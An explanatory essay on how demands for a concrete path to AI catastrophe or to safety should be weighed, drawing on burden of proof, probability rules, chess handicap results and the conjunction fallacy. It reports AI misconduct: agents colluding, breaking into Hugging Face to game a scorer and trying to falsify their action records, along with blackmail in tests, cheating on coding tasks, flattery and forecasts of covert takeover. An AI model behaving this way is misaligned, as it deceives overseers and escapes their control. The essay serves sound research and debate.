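# The burden of detail in arguments about whether AI catastrophe can be prevented

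## What is the burden of detail, and who places it on whom?

The burden of detail is the demand that one side of an argument give a concrete, step-by-step account of how some outcome would come about. If that side has none, the person making the demand counts the lack against its conclusion. Both sides make this demand in arguments about AI catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI). People who doubt the danger ask exactly how it would happen, and people who fear it ask exactly how anyone would prevent it.

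In 2023 the computer scientist Nello Cristianini wrote that extinction "calls for very specific explanations", and put the burden of giving them on those who warn of it. The same year, *P(doom|AGI) is high*, an essay entered in a contest on AI risk run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the burden on those who think catastrophe is unlikely. "P(doom|AGI)" means the probability of catastrophe if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The essayist estimated it at about 90%, and could not understand why many people who take the danger seriously still put it between 1% and 10%, or what they thought would happen in the other 90 to 99% of cases. The essayist offered up to $1,000 for "a detailed technical argument" that the figure is 10% or less. A commenter called this an "isolated demand for rigor", because the commenter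 knew of no detailed technical argument for a figure above 10% either, and thought the chances were hard to reason about.

The two demands share the form "you have no concrete path to X, therefore not X." For Cristianini X is extinction, and for the essayist X is safety. Neither writer stated the inference this plainly, but without something like it, a missing answer would not settle the question.

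The inference from "nobody has a concrete path to X" to "X will not happen" is not valid by itself. If nobody has a concrete path to catastrophe and nobody has one to safety, it implies both that catastrophe will not happen and that it will. Anyone who relies on the inference must be adding a premise, and which premise depends on what the demand is for.

### Three readings of the demand

Sometimes the person asking for detail just wants to know what the other side has in mind. In 2023 a number of AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A week later the education company DeepLearning.AI published a letter titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, which expressed respect for the signatories and asked for a conversation about which risks were realistic. People who are worried about catastrophe make such requests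 too. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio set out the arguments in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* partly because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". If nobody answers a request of this kind, the asker stays puzzled, but that by itself doesn't show how likely catastrophe is.

Other people argue that capable researchers have looked for a way that AI could kill everyone, or for a way to keep a superhuman system under control, and have not found one, so there probably isn't one. This treats the failed search as evidence for a claim about the world, and the strength of that evidence depends on whether the search would have found a way if one existed. The essayist argued partly in this way, taking the slow progress of alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend) as a sign that the problem is very hard.

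The demand can also be a rule about who loses by default. Under such a rule, a party loses if it had a duty to produce the path and did not, even if the path's absence makes nothing more or less probable. The essayist wrote that "the default is doom" and that AI companies now have the burden of proving their products safe. A sceptic who treats survival as the default, and every warning as a claim awaiting proof, applies the same kind of rule to the other side. Either choice of default needs its own defence, for instance an argument about how much harm a mistake would do, because the missing path does not justify it.

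People switch between these readings, often within a page. The 2023 essay contains all of them: an admission of puzzlement, an inference from slow progress, and a rule that puts the burden on the companies. This makes the demand hard to satisfy, because an answer that clears up the puzzlement still leaves the default in place. After replying to a string of comments, the essayist reported that none was satisfying and that the bounty was still open.

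### Burden of proof

The rule about defaults comes from law, where it is more exact. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?*, a reference page by the courts' law librarians, uses the definition in *Black's Law Dictionary*: the burden of proof is a party's duty to prove a disputed assertion, and it determines which party loses when there is no evidence or the answer is too hard to find. One part of it, the burden of production, is the duty to bring enough evidence that a court could rationally find in that party's favour if it drew every reasonable inference that party's way. The other part, the burden of persuasion, is the duty to convince the judge or jury, usually that the fact is more probable than not, according to Merriam-Webster's *burden of* entries.

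Suppose a landlord keeps a deposit, claiming that the tenant burned the carpet. A dated photograph of the burn might meet the burden of production. If the tenant then shows that the previous tenant smoked, and the judge cannot tell who burned the carpet, the landlord has failed to persuade and must return the money. The landlord loses even though the judge has not found the tenant innocent, because the law settled beforehand who loses when the judge cannot tell.

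In arguments about AI, a side can fail to meet the burden of proof and still be right, so a verdict that it "has not made its case" is weak evidence about the probability of catastrophe. The burden of production is also much easier to meet than the burden of persuasion. A rough mechanism, with some evidence that its parts work, may be enough to deserve a hearing even if it is far from persuasive. A person who refuses to consider a danger or a defence until someone supplies every step is demanding at least as much for a hearing as a verdict would require. These arguments also have no judge with the authority to allocate the burden, and each side allocates it to the other.

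### Isolated demands for rigour

The commenter's phrase comes from the blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor*. Alexander imagines the philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle thief who tells each rancher that nothing stays the same from one moment to the next, so the cow no longer belongs to the rancher. Yet Heraclitus expects the bank to recognise him when he comes back for his money. In another of Alexander's examples, a "Science Czar" keeps raising the standard for studies that favour a minimum wage, asking for stricter statistics, then a randomised trial, then proof that nobody hid unwelcome results. But he accepts a statistically insignificant trend in six Ohio restaurants as proof of the opposite. Each of his objections to the favourable studies is reasonable on its own, but he is wrong to apply them to only one side.

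Alexander's test is whether the person would apply the same standard everywhere else. A sceptic who wants every step of an extinction scenario should be willing to give every step by which a world with superhuman AI stays safe, and someone who wants a technical proof of safety should have something comparable for doom. The essayist partly answered this charge by asking the commenter to match the essay's roughly thousand words with a thousand for the other side. The commenter was willing, but could not work out what the essay's premises were. The essayist could also have said that the two sides do not start level because doom is the default, but that would turn the complaint about rigour back into the original dispute about whether doom is the default.

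There is a little evidence that pessimists about AI risk explain more than optimists do. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Pessimistic conclusions rested on 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones on 5.47. They suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue at greater length. The gap is small, the data come from one podcast, and the number of premises does not measure their quality.

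Koçak and colleagues found that, on existential risk, disputes about causes made up 40% of the basic disagreements and forecasts another 26%. Facts about the present made up only 19% of the disagreements, although they were 39% of the premises. In comparing the AI researcher Yann LeCun with the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, they found that both regard extinction as unacceptable and broadly agree about the current technology. LeCun expects capability to arrive gradually, with personal AI assistants blocking hostile persuasion much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. The two camps disagree mostly about how one thing would lead to the next, so it is not surprising that each asks the other to lay out the steps.

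### "Given", "and", "or"

We can calculate the probability of a path from the probabilities of its steps. This requires conditional probability, which is the probability of one event given that another has happened, written P(B|A). For example, suppose a traveller has to change trains, and the first train is late on 20% of days. The traveller misses the connection half the time when the first train is late, but only 2% of the time when it is punctual. So P(missed|late) is 50%.

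The chance that two things both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A).

The first train is late and the traveller misses the connection on 20% × 50% = 10% of days. The traveller misses 11.6% of connections overall, and multiplying 20% by that figure would give 2.3%, less than a quarter of the right answer. The rule works even when the events are not independent, as long as the second number is the conditional probability.

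The chance that at least one of two things happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

If it rains on 10% of a commuter's mornings, the buses are on strike on 10%, and both happen on 1%, then 19% of mornings are bad. Adding 10% and 10% counts the mornings with both problems twice, so we subtract 1%.

A model is conjunctive if the outcome needs all of its conditions, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, a disaster is at most as probable as its least probable condition in a conjunctive model, and at least as probable as its most probable condition in a disjunctive one. The entry adds that both models are simplifications and that real disasters mix them.

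A conjunctive risk can still be large, and a disjunctive risk can still be small. Ten necessary conditions, each 99% likely given the ones before it, have about a 90% chance of all holding. Ten alternative causes, each with a 0.1% chance of occurring, give a total risk of at most 1%.

### One event, two descriptions

Someone with an early flight relies on two alarm clocks. Oversleeping is conjunctive if we list the clocks, since both must fail, and waking is disjunctive, since either clock is enough. But oversleeping is disjunctive if we list its possible causes, such as a power cut or forgetting to set the clocks, since either would be enough. Whether an outcome is conjunctive or disjunctive can therefore depend on what we list.

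"Catastrophe happens" and "every safeguard fails" can describe the same event in this way. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use both descriptions. Their existential outcome is extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, or permanent disempowerment. To avoid it, humanity must avoid all three, so here safety has the "and". They also sketch a route along which alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention and recovery all fail. On that route catastrophe has the "and", and a single effective barrier could stop it, though they warn that some routes bypass some barriers. Engineers have known this equivalence for decades. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that would produce it. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written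 for NASA, treat the success tree as its logical complement, with each "and" changed to "or" and each "or" to "and".

So "conjunctive" and "disjunctive" describe a model. Someone who calls AI risk disjunctive has chosen a list of problems and must still defend what is on it. This was the underlying disagreement between the essayist and the commenter. The essayist objected to a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which lists conditions that must all hold for catastrophe, because it assumes "we're fine by default". (A related criticism is that long lists of stages push estimates misleadingly low, which is called the multiple-stage fallacy.) The essayist preferred to list unsolved problems, including misuse and coordination, any one of which could be fatal. The commenter answered that anyone arguing this way has to show, for each problem, that failure there would probably lead to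 doom even if everything else went well.

The commenter applied this to an argument by the alignment researcher Nate Soares, in which having less than twenty years to prepare for AGI is enough alone for doom. To accept that argument, one would have to believe both that competent researchers would fail to solve a "pretty easy" technical problem in time and that AIs with the wrong values would then probably not leave people alive. The commenter seems to be right about this, and the lesson also applies to models like Carlsmith's. Anyone who lists necessary conditions should give a reason to think that each one is necessary.

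Bengio's FAQ contains a compact mixed model. It asks readers for four probabilities. A is that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. B is that, given A, someone will deliberately set such a system a catastrophic goal. C is that, given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is that, given A and either B or C, existing defences will protect us. The risk, if society makes no relevant changes, is then approximately

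P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D)).

The middle bracket represents the "or" and the outer multiplications represent the "and". With made-up values of 50%, 20%, 30% and 80% for A, B, C and D, the answer is 4.4%. The bracket treats B and C as independent once A is true. This assumption is questionable, but without it the answer would still be between 3% and 5%. Changing D has a much larger effect, since the risk is 0.44% at 98% confidence in existing defences and nearly 20% at 10% confidence. A sceptic who demands a concrete path usually wants detail about A, B and C, while a worried person who makes the same demand wants detail about D.

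### Which catastrophe, and how likely?

How much detail anyone owes depends on what they claim. Sienicki and Sienicki write that the distinctions between their endpoints "set the evidential burden", since it is easier to show that AI could cause severe disruption than that it could kill everyone. Anyone who claims that AI could cause extinction has to explain why dispersed populations would not survive somewhere. Permanent loss of control might involve no disaster at all, only a long transfer of decisions that people could eventually no longer take back. The term "AI catastrophe" covers both outcomes here, but many writers define it differently. The 2023 essay is mostly about everyone being killed, but invites less convinced readers to think of a disaster that kills over a tenth of humanity and ends civilisation as we know it.

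Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe vary widely. Three of the five experts questioned in The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* said no. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, reports estimates of 99.99% from Yampolskiy and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It reports no number from LeCun, only his view that catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gives 10% to 20%. Humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore 1 in 10,000 by Yampolskiy's estimate and at least 8,000 in 10,000 by Hinton's. Different meanings of "doom" explain some of the gap, but hardly a factor of thousands. Hinton calls all such numbers, including his own, wild guesses.

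## When is the lack of a concrete path evidence that there is none?

An argument from ignorance infers that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or true because nobody has shown it to be false. Logic textbooks list it as a fallacy, but people are often right to draw conclusions from failed searches. Someone who looks through a small, tidy drawer and sees no passport can conclude that the passport is somewhere else. Someone who glances into a cluttered attic can't conclude that, because they could easily have missed it.

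Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, makes the difference exact. Let p be the probability, before anyone searches, that a path to some outcome exists. Let d be the probability that the search would find the path if there is one. If the search never mistakes a dead end for a path, then

P(path exists | search finds nothing) = p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)).

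If the prior probability that a path exists is 50%, and a search finds an existing path 80% of the time, then in 100 such cases a path exists in 50 and the search misses it in 10 of those. The search also finds nothing in the 50 cases where there is no path. So a path exists in 10 of the 60 cases where the search finds nothing, or about 17%. If the search finds an existing path only 10% of the time, it misses 45 of the 50, so a path exists in 45 of the 95 cases where it finds nothing, or about 47%.

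A sceptic who points out that nobody has found a way for AI to kill everyone may therefore have strong evidence or almost none. People who agree on how good the search was can also reach different conclusions because their priors differ. If a search had an 80% chance of finding a path that existed, and it found none, someone who was 90% confident beforehand that there was a path would still be 64% confident, while someone who started at 5% would fall to 1%.

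Additional failed searches are stronger evidence that no path exists if the searches are independent. If each search had a 10% chance of finding a path that exists, ten independent failures would lower a 50% prior that there is one to about 26%. But if all ten searchers think of the same few weapons and would overlook the same things, their ten failures are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

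For catastrophe, there are reasons to think d is low. The searchers are human, and the path might be one that only a better planner would notice. Anyone who found a way to kill everyone would also have good reason not to publish it. But people have studied pandemics and nuclear war for decades, so a search among known weapons could be fairly thorough.

### The same formula for safety

Now let p be the probability that there is a workable way to keep superhuman AI under control, and d the probability that alignment research would have found it by now if it existed. The essayist who put doom at about 90% took slow progress as a sign that the problem is very hard. With the same made-up numbers, not having found a solution lowers the probability that one exists to 17% if the field had an 80% chance of finding it, but only to 47% if the field had a 10% chance. Someone who describes alignment research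 as young, small and short of good theory is giving reasons for a low d, so they can't also treat the field's failure as strong evidence that no solution exists.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, face a version of this problem. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Kraus (2025) notes their claim that people cannot tell right solutions to the alignment problem from wrong ones. If so, a correct solution could already be in print without anyone knowing, and the apparent lack of one is weak evidence that none exists. The claim is still bad news, since a solution that nobody can recognise is not much use.

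An AI could follow a path to catastrophe that no human ever thought of, whereas a path to safety that nobody has thought of helps only if people happen to take it, for instance because ordinary training turns out to work well enough.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky has a general reason for expecting people not to see the path in advance, but he thinks the outcome can be predictable anyway. *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) imagines the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to guess either one's moves, and in any given position he would guess the same move for both. He can still test his belief that Kasparov is better by predicting that Kasparov will win, and a draw or a loss would count against that belief.

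Another of his examples is a ride to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can predict the arrival without predicting any of the turns, but has to know that the driver wants to get there, knows the streets, and plans well enough to manage it.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument on their book's website, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, using Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. They could not predict its moves against them, but could easily predict that it would win. They conclude that as an AI gets smarter, it becomes harder to predict its steps but easier to predict that it will achieve its goals.

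This is correct as a point about prediction, and not very mysterious. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* compared it to a thermostat set to 20°C. Anyone can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, because the thermostat responds to whatever happens. The commenter added that the reason to expect Kasparov to win is his record of beating other masters.

The prediction that Stockfish will beat a human player rests on evidence, though not on evidence about which moves it will make. Its programmers built it to win, and a huge number of games show that it plays better than people. Skill also decides chess, since there are no dice, both players see the whole board, and the two sides start with equal pieces.

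All of this is harder to establish for a conflict between people and AI. A superintelligence would have superior skill by definition, but it is uncertain whether anyone will build one soon. Much of the alignment debate is about whether it would want something incompatible with human survival. Kraus also argues that intelligence is not the same as power. Even a very intelligent system might need slow laboratory work to develop new weapons, and it could face billions of people and perhaps billions of other capable AI agents, all wanting to stop any single agent from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those other agents on their side. Kraus thinks this may be easier than they expect and might not have to work perfectly.

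People would also start with the armies, factories and power stations. In chess terms, the AI would begin the game with pieces missing.

### Chess with missing pieces

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tested how much missing pieces matter by playing the chess engine Stockfish 14. titotal has an Elo chess rating of about 1100, compared with about 2200 for a master, above 2800 for the world's best player and about 3550 for Stockfish. An Elo calculation gave titotal one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten, mostly by avoiding blunders and trading pieces at every opportunity. When it started without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the time. When it started without a rook, it beat titotal about twenty times before the first draw, and titotal needed some thirty more games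 to get a win.

This leads titotal to conclude that there is always some disadvantage that intelligence can't overcome. That seems right, but it is hard to guess in advance how large the disadvantage has to be. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, an earlier essay, estimated that without its queen AlphaZero would play chess at a rating of only about 1500, so a grandmaster should reliably crush it. ("ANI" is AI that is good at one narrow task.)

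Since then, several people working independently of the regular Leela Chess Zero project have adapted its chess engine for handicap games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a human now needs to be nearly an international master (around 2400, one title below grandmaster) to break even in blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game, when the engine starts without its queen. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run these versions, reports on the engine's three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players. Nakamura lost 14–2 when the engine gave up a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it gave up a rook. He drew the match in which it gave up its queen, which was played faster than blitz.

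In a later challenge, the engine gave up its queen in return for a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games against it, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) names only one player who finished ahead, Jeffery Xiong, by 20 to 14.

Humans do much better against handicapped engines in slower games. In Jerusalem, 17 players with an average rating of about 2170 played 31 games in which the engine started without one of its rooks and the players had ninety minutes each. The engine still won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, while moving at blitz speed and playing up to a dozen games at once. But the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the engine played about 600 points below its level in blitz with the same handicap, and that an international master would score 50% at the slow pace. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel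 Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes a message from Kaufman saying that Benjamin, a grandmaster, led 4–3 against an engine without a knight with one slow game left, so Benjamin could not lose the match.

These results support both sides a little. A big enough handicap beats superhuman skill, so we can't safely infer that the smarter side will win. But the earlier essay's guess about the queen was far too optimistic for fast games, and the handicap needed to beat an engine grew when people trained engines to play with one. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes a tremendous improvement at knight odds to a specialised network. The weaker side also needs time to use its extra material.

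As titotal says, none of this shows what advantage in a conflict with AI would be equivalent to a queen in chess. The real world has hidden information, new technology and people who change sides, which all help the more intelligent party, but people could also start with a far greater advantage than one piece. A commenter on titotal's post objected that a hostile AI would stay hidden until it was sure to win. If so, the AI's initial handicap matters less than whether people would notice its intentions before it overcame that handicap.

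### When nobody could see the path

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no human could foresee a superintelligence's plan, then d is zero and the formula leaves the prior unchanged. A failed search should not change a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, whether that estimate was 1% or 90%.

The chess argument is a good answer to a sceptic who treats the missing path as proof of safety, but it gives no reason to think catastrophe more likely. People would be just as unable to describe a path if none existed. To raise anyone's estimate, its proponents must also show, among other things, that the AI would want to win and that its handicap would not be decisive. Similarly, an optimist who expects a solution that nobody can yet imagine may be right, but the fact that nobody can imagine it is no reason to believe it exists.

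The formula also limits how people can respond to a search's success or failure. With a 50% prior that a path exists and a 10% detection rate, the search has a 5% chance of finding a path, which would raise the probability that one exists to 100%, and a 95% chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to about 47%. Weighted by the chance of each result, these two probabilities average 50%. So anyone who would become more worried if they saw a convincing path to catastrophe must become at least slightly less worried if a serious search fails to find one.

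### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of never becoming less worried, whatever happens. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and write that their critics think their work will destroy the world. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence. But they argue that a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives should make testable predictions about weaker systems too. A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, and they call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable."

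Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory most naturally predicts that people would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone. Millions of people use these systems every day, often with new tools and in situations that the training data did not cover, and such plots turn up rarely if ever. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this objection and reply that a chatbot's friendly talk is poor evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it repeatedly until it talked that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies, since the cookies might be part of a plot to poison the office. They consider such a plot implausible without specific evidence for it.

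The comparison with co-workers shows that a hidden motive does not become likely just because it would explain what we see. However, people trust their co-workers because of long experience with human beings, and nobody has comparable experience with superhuman AI. How much friendly behaviour should reassure us depends on how likely it would be under each theory of what training produces. Suppose it is 95% likely if ordinary training produces decent motives, and 80% likely if training produces strange motives and hides them. Someone who began with each theory at 50% should then put strange motives at 46%. That is a small change, but for there to be no change, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to hold that friendly behaviour is equally likely under both theories.

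The book's online supplement offers evidence from existing systems, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks, extreme flattery of users and a burst of antisemitism from the chatbot Grok. Yudkowsky and Soares say one would expect this behaviour if AIs have alien drives, but not if AIs are easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of it is recognisably human, so it fits a theory of "human drives" better. Both sides can cite the same evidence because neither has said precisely enough what an alien drive would look like.

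It is also unclear how much credit the prediction deserves. A commenter on the essay pointed out that researchers knew decades ago that AI systems exploit badly designed rewards. In 1998, a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because its designers rewarded it for moving towards the goal but forgot to penalise it for moving away. Cheating on coding tests is evidence against the view that training delivers exactly what developers want, but most of the field expected some cheating, so it does little to favour Yudkowsky's theory over milder ones.

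One defender of the book argued that the dangerous behaviour may not appear, or may be trivially easy to correct, until systems are very capable, so the case for expecting it has to be partly logical. The same commenter added that when researchers do produce the behaviour in an experiment, critics call the set-up artificial, although it was only meant to show that such behaviour is plausible. Another defender thought the argument about alien preferences was a distraction, since even a single human with superhuman intelligence would be dangerous simply by having different preferences from everyone else.

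Some defenders also say that observations can only test one theory against another. The view that AI will become very powerful and turn out fine has so far predicted much the same world as the view that it will become very powerful and kill everyone. This is a fair reply to critics who treat untestability as a problem only for pessimists, but it doesn't justify confidence in either view, since it implies that the evidence has not yet distinguished between them. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, an EA Forum post that responds to the essay point by point, agrees that a theory needs testable predictions about earlier systems and is wary of assigning high probabilities to doom.

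The chess argument is not a complete answer here either, because a theory that predicts an outcome usually also predicts, at least roughly, something about the steps leading to it. A novice who expects Stockfish to win can also predict that it will usually have the better position after thirty moves, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say roughly where to look for it beforehand.

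### What should each side have expected by now?

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about training, AI systems should keep acquiring aims that their developers did not intend, and those aims should cause more trouble as the systems become more capable and gain more freedom to act. The systems should also get better at hiding what they are doing. But they wouldn't necessarily talk about killing anyone while they are still too weak to do it.

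Barnett and colleagues expect the most plausible risks to resemble existing problems, such as flattery and "reward hacking" (getting a good score without doing the intended task). They also expect developers to fix these problems from one version to the next, as they say OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

In July 2026, eight months after the essay was published, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for the evaluation group METR. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

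The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer judged their work so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. They had already worked out how to generate the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. They also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and had some small successes.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators write that the report discloses any removal that mattered to their conclusions. The finding on motive rests largely on what the agents wrote in their messages and reasoning.

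That finding fits what the critics expected in one respect. The investigators reported no plot to kill people, and trying to fool a scorer is a familiar kind of reward hacking. The aim was not very alien either, since a good score is close to what developers reward in training. But the critics also expected this sort of problem to become more manageable, and the incident was much worse than earlier ones. Cotra (2026) recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that six months earlier, a typical publicly documented case involved a single agent that edited a test or opened a file it was not supposed to see.

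Yudkowsky and Soares would have expected the unintended aim and the attempts at concealment, but would have had more trouble predicting what the aim was. They argue that such aims are practically impossible to predict, so it is hard to count any particular motive as evidence against their theory. A simple wish for a good score does not fully explain the agents' behavior either, because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The incident seems to be moderate evidence against the view that iteration is steadily solving the problem, and much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

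Cotra draws a more alarming conclusion. She writes that, compared with the cases of six months before, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover in which agents first take over the AI company itself. She expects that within another six months AI agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside such a company. This forecast is about what agents will be able to do, so it could be correct even if none of them tries. Clearer evidence would come from whether investigators with good access keep finding only attempts to pass tests as the agents become more capable, or start finding attempts to gain lasting control.

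Her essay is also evidence about how likely people are to find a path by thinking about it. Cotra had studied AI risk professionally, and the break-in was already public when she began to investigate it. She still expected a handful of agents trying to steal answers, and she lists five things she got badly wrong about the incident. If an expert can be so mistaken about the path to something that has already happened, d is probably low for paths to things that haven't. This is only one case, though, and it comes from events that occurred. The many disasters that nobody could describe in advance and that never happened left no incident reports to compare it with.

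## Why does detail make a story more believable and less probable?

Suppose a sceptic asks how AI could cause a catastrophe, and someone answers with a story in which an AI system copies itself to outside servers, earns money online and pays a laboratory to make a deadly virus. The story comes true only if every detail does, but AI could also cause a catastrophe without a laboratory or a virus. The story is therefore less probable than an AI catastrophe of any kind, yet many people would find it more convincing than the statement that AI might cause one.

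The relevant law is the conjunction rule, which is also why a disaster in a conjunctive model is at most as probable as its least probable condition:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

It holds because every case in which A and B both happen is also a case in which B happens.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people easily break this rule. In the best-known experiment from their 1983 paper, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, students read about Linda, an outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. When asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, 85% of the 142 students chose the second.

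Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how well a description fits instead of how probable it is. The sketch of Linda's personality makes her sound more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. When the researchers left out the sketch and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone rated "bank teller" at least as probable as "feminist bank teller."

Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", in case the students had taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answers reasonable. With the new wording, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake on a version that presented the two statements directly.

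Professional knowledge did not help much either. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 doctors to rank the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in the lung, or some similar condition, might have. On average, 91% of the rankings placed the combination of a typical and an untypical symptom above the untypical symptom alone. Nearly all of those asked said they had understood that the patient could have other symptoms too.

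### The forecasters in Istanbul

The experiment closest to arguments about AI took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Its 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would completely suspend relations, both in 1983. Both groups used a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

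The forecasters' average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together, so they gave the more specific event over three times the probability of the less specific one. (These are geometric means, which suit estimates that differ by factors of ten.) The effect was smaller among students who estimated the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people in 1983. They gave 2.2% to such a flood somewhere in North America and 3.1% to one caused by an earthquake in California.

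Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none of them individually broke the conjunction rule. But their estimates depended heavily on whether someone had mentioned a cause. An invasion of Poland can't have been a new idea to many of them, because the country had been under martial law since December 1981. If reading about it did alert some forecasters to a route to the break that the other group had overlooked, they might have put the probability of a break by any route even higher than 0.47%, and the mistake would be the other group's failure to think of an invasion.

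Tversky and Kahneman suggest that adding a cause makes a story more believable because people naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. A break in relations would have been quite likely if Soviet troops had entered Poland. That high conditional probability raises people's estimate of the chance that both events would happen, although an invasion was itself unlikely. Similarly, a reader who is sure that a hostile superintelligence could kill everyone may carry some of that confidence over to a story that also requires someone to build one. Another who is sure that strict inspections of data centres would prevent catastrophe may forget to ask whether governments will agree to them.

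Adding a motive, like adding a cause, can make a claim seem more likely. In another experiment, students ranked the likelihood of conclusions that a police investigation might reach about a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling. 23% of them ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict, but 50% did when the list added that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. The claim with the motive is less probable because it excludes cases in which he killed the employee for some other reason.

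Tversky and Kahneman write that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but can be "highly misleading" as the main way of estimating its probability. They also warn that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the error rates they found do not measure how often people make such errors in ordinary life.

### Burdensome details

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this research to predictions about the future in *Burdensome Details* (2007), an essay about the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts. In a companion essay, *Conjunction Fallacy*, he asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to their "amazing, futuristic predictions". *[SEQ RERUN] Burdensome Details*, a later thread on the forum LessWrong, summarises the remedy as feeling each extra detail drive the probability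 of a claim towards zero.

Some details lower a story's probability far more than others. If a story has a 10% probability and a new detail is 90% likely given the rest of the story, the longer story has a probability of 9%. If the new detail is only 5% likely given the rest, the longer story's probability is 0.5%. Saying that a dangerous AI will run in a data centre makes a story only slightly less probable, but naming the data centre makes it much less probable.

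There is also a sensible reason why people trust detail. A commenter in the same thread pointed out that when someone accuses another member of their tribe, giving the time and place makes the accuser more believable. Liars find it harder to supply consistent details, and other people can check the details. A forecaster has not witnessed the future, so vivid details in a forecast are not this kind of evidence. They may still show that the forecaster has thought about whether one step could lead to the next.

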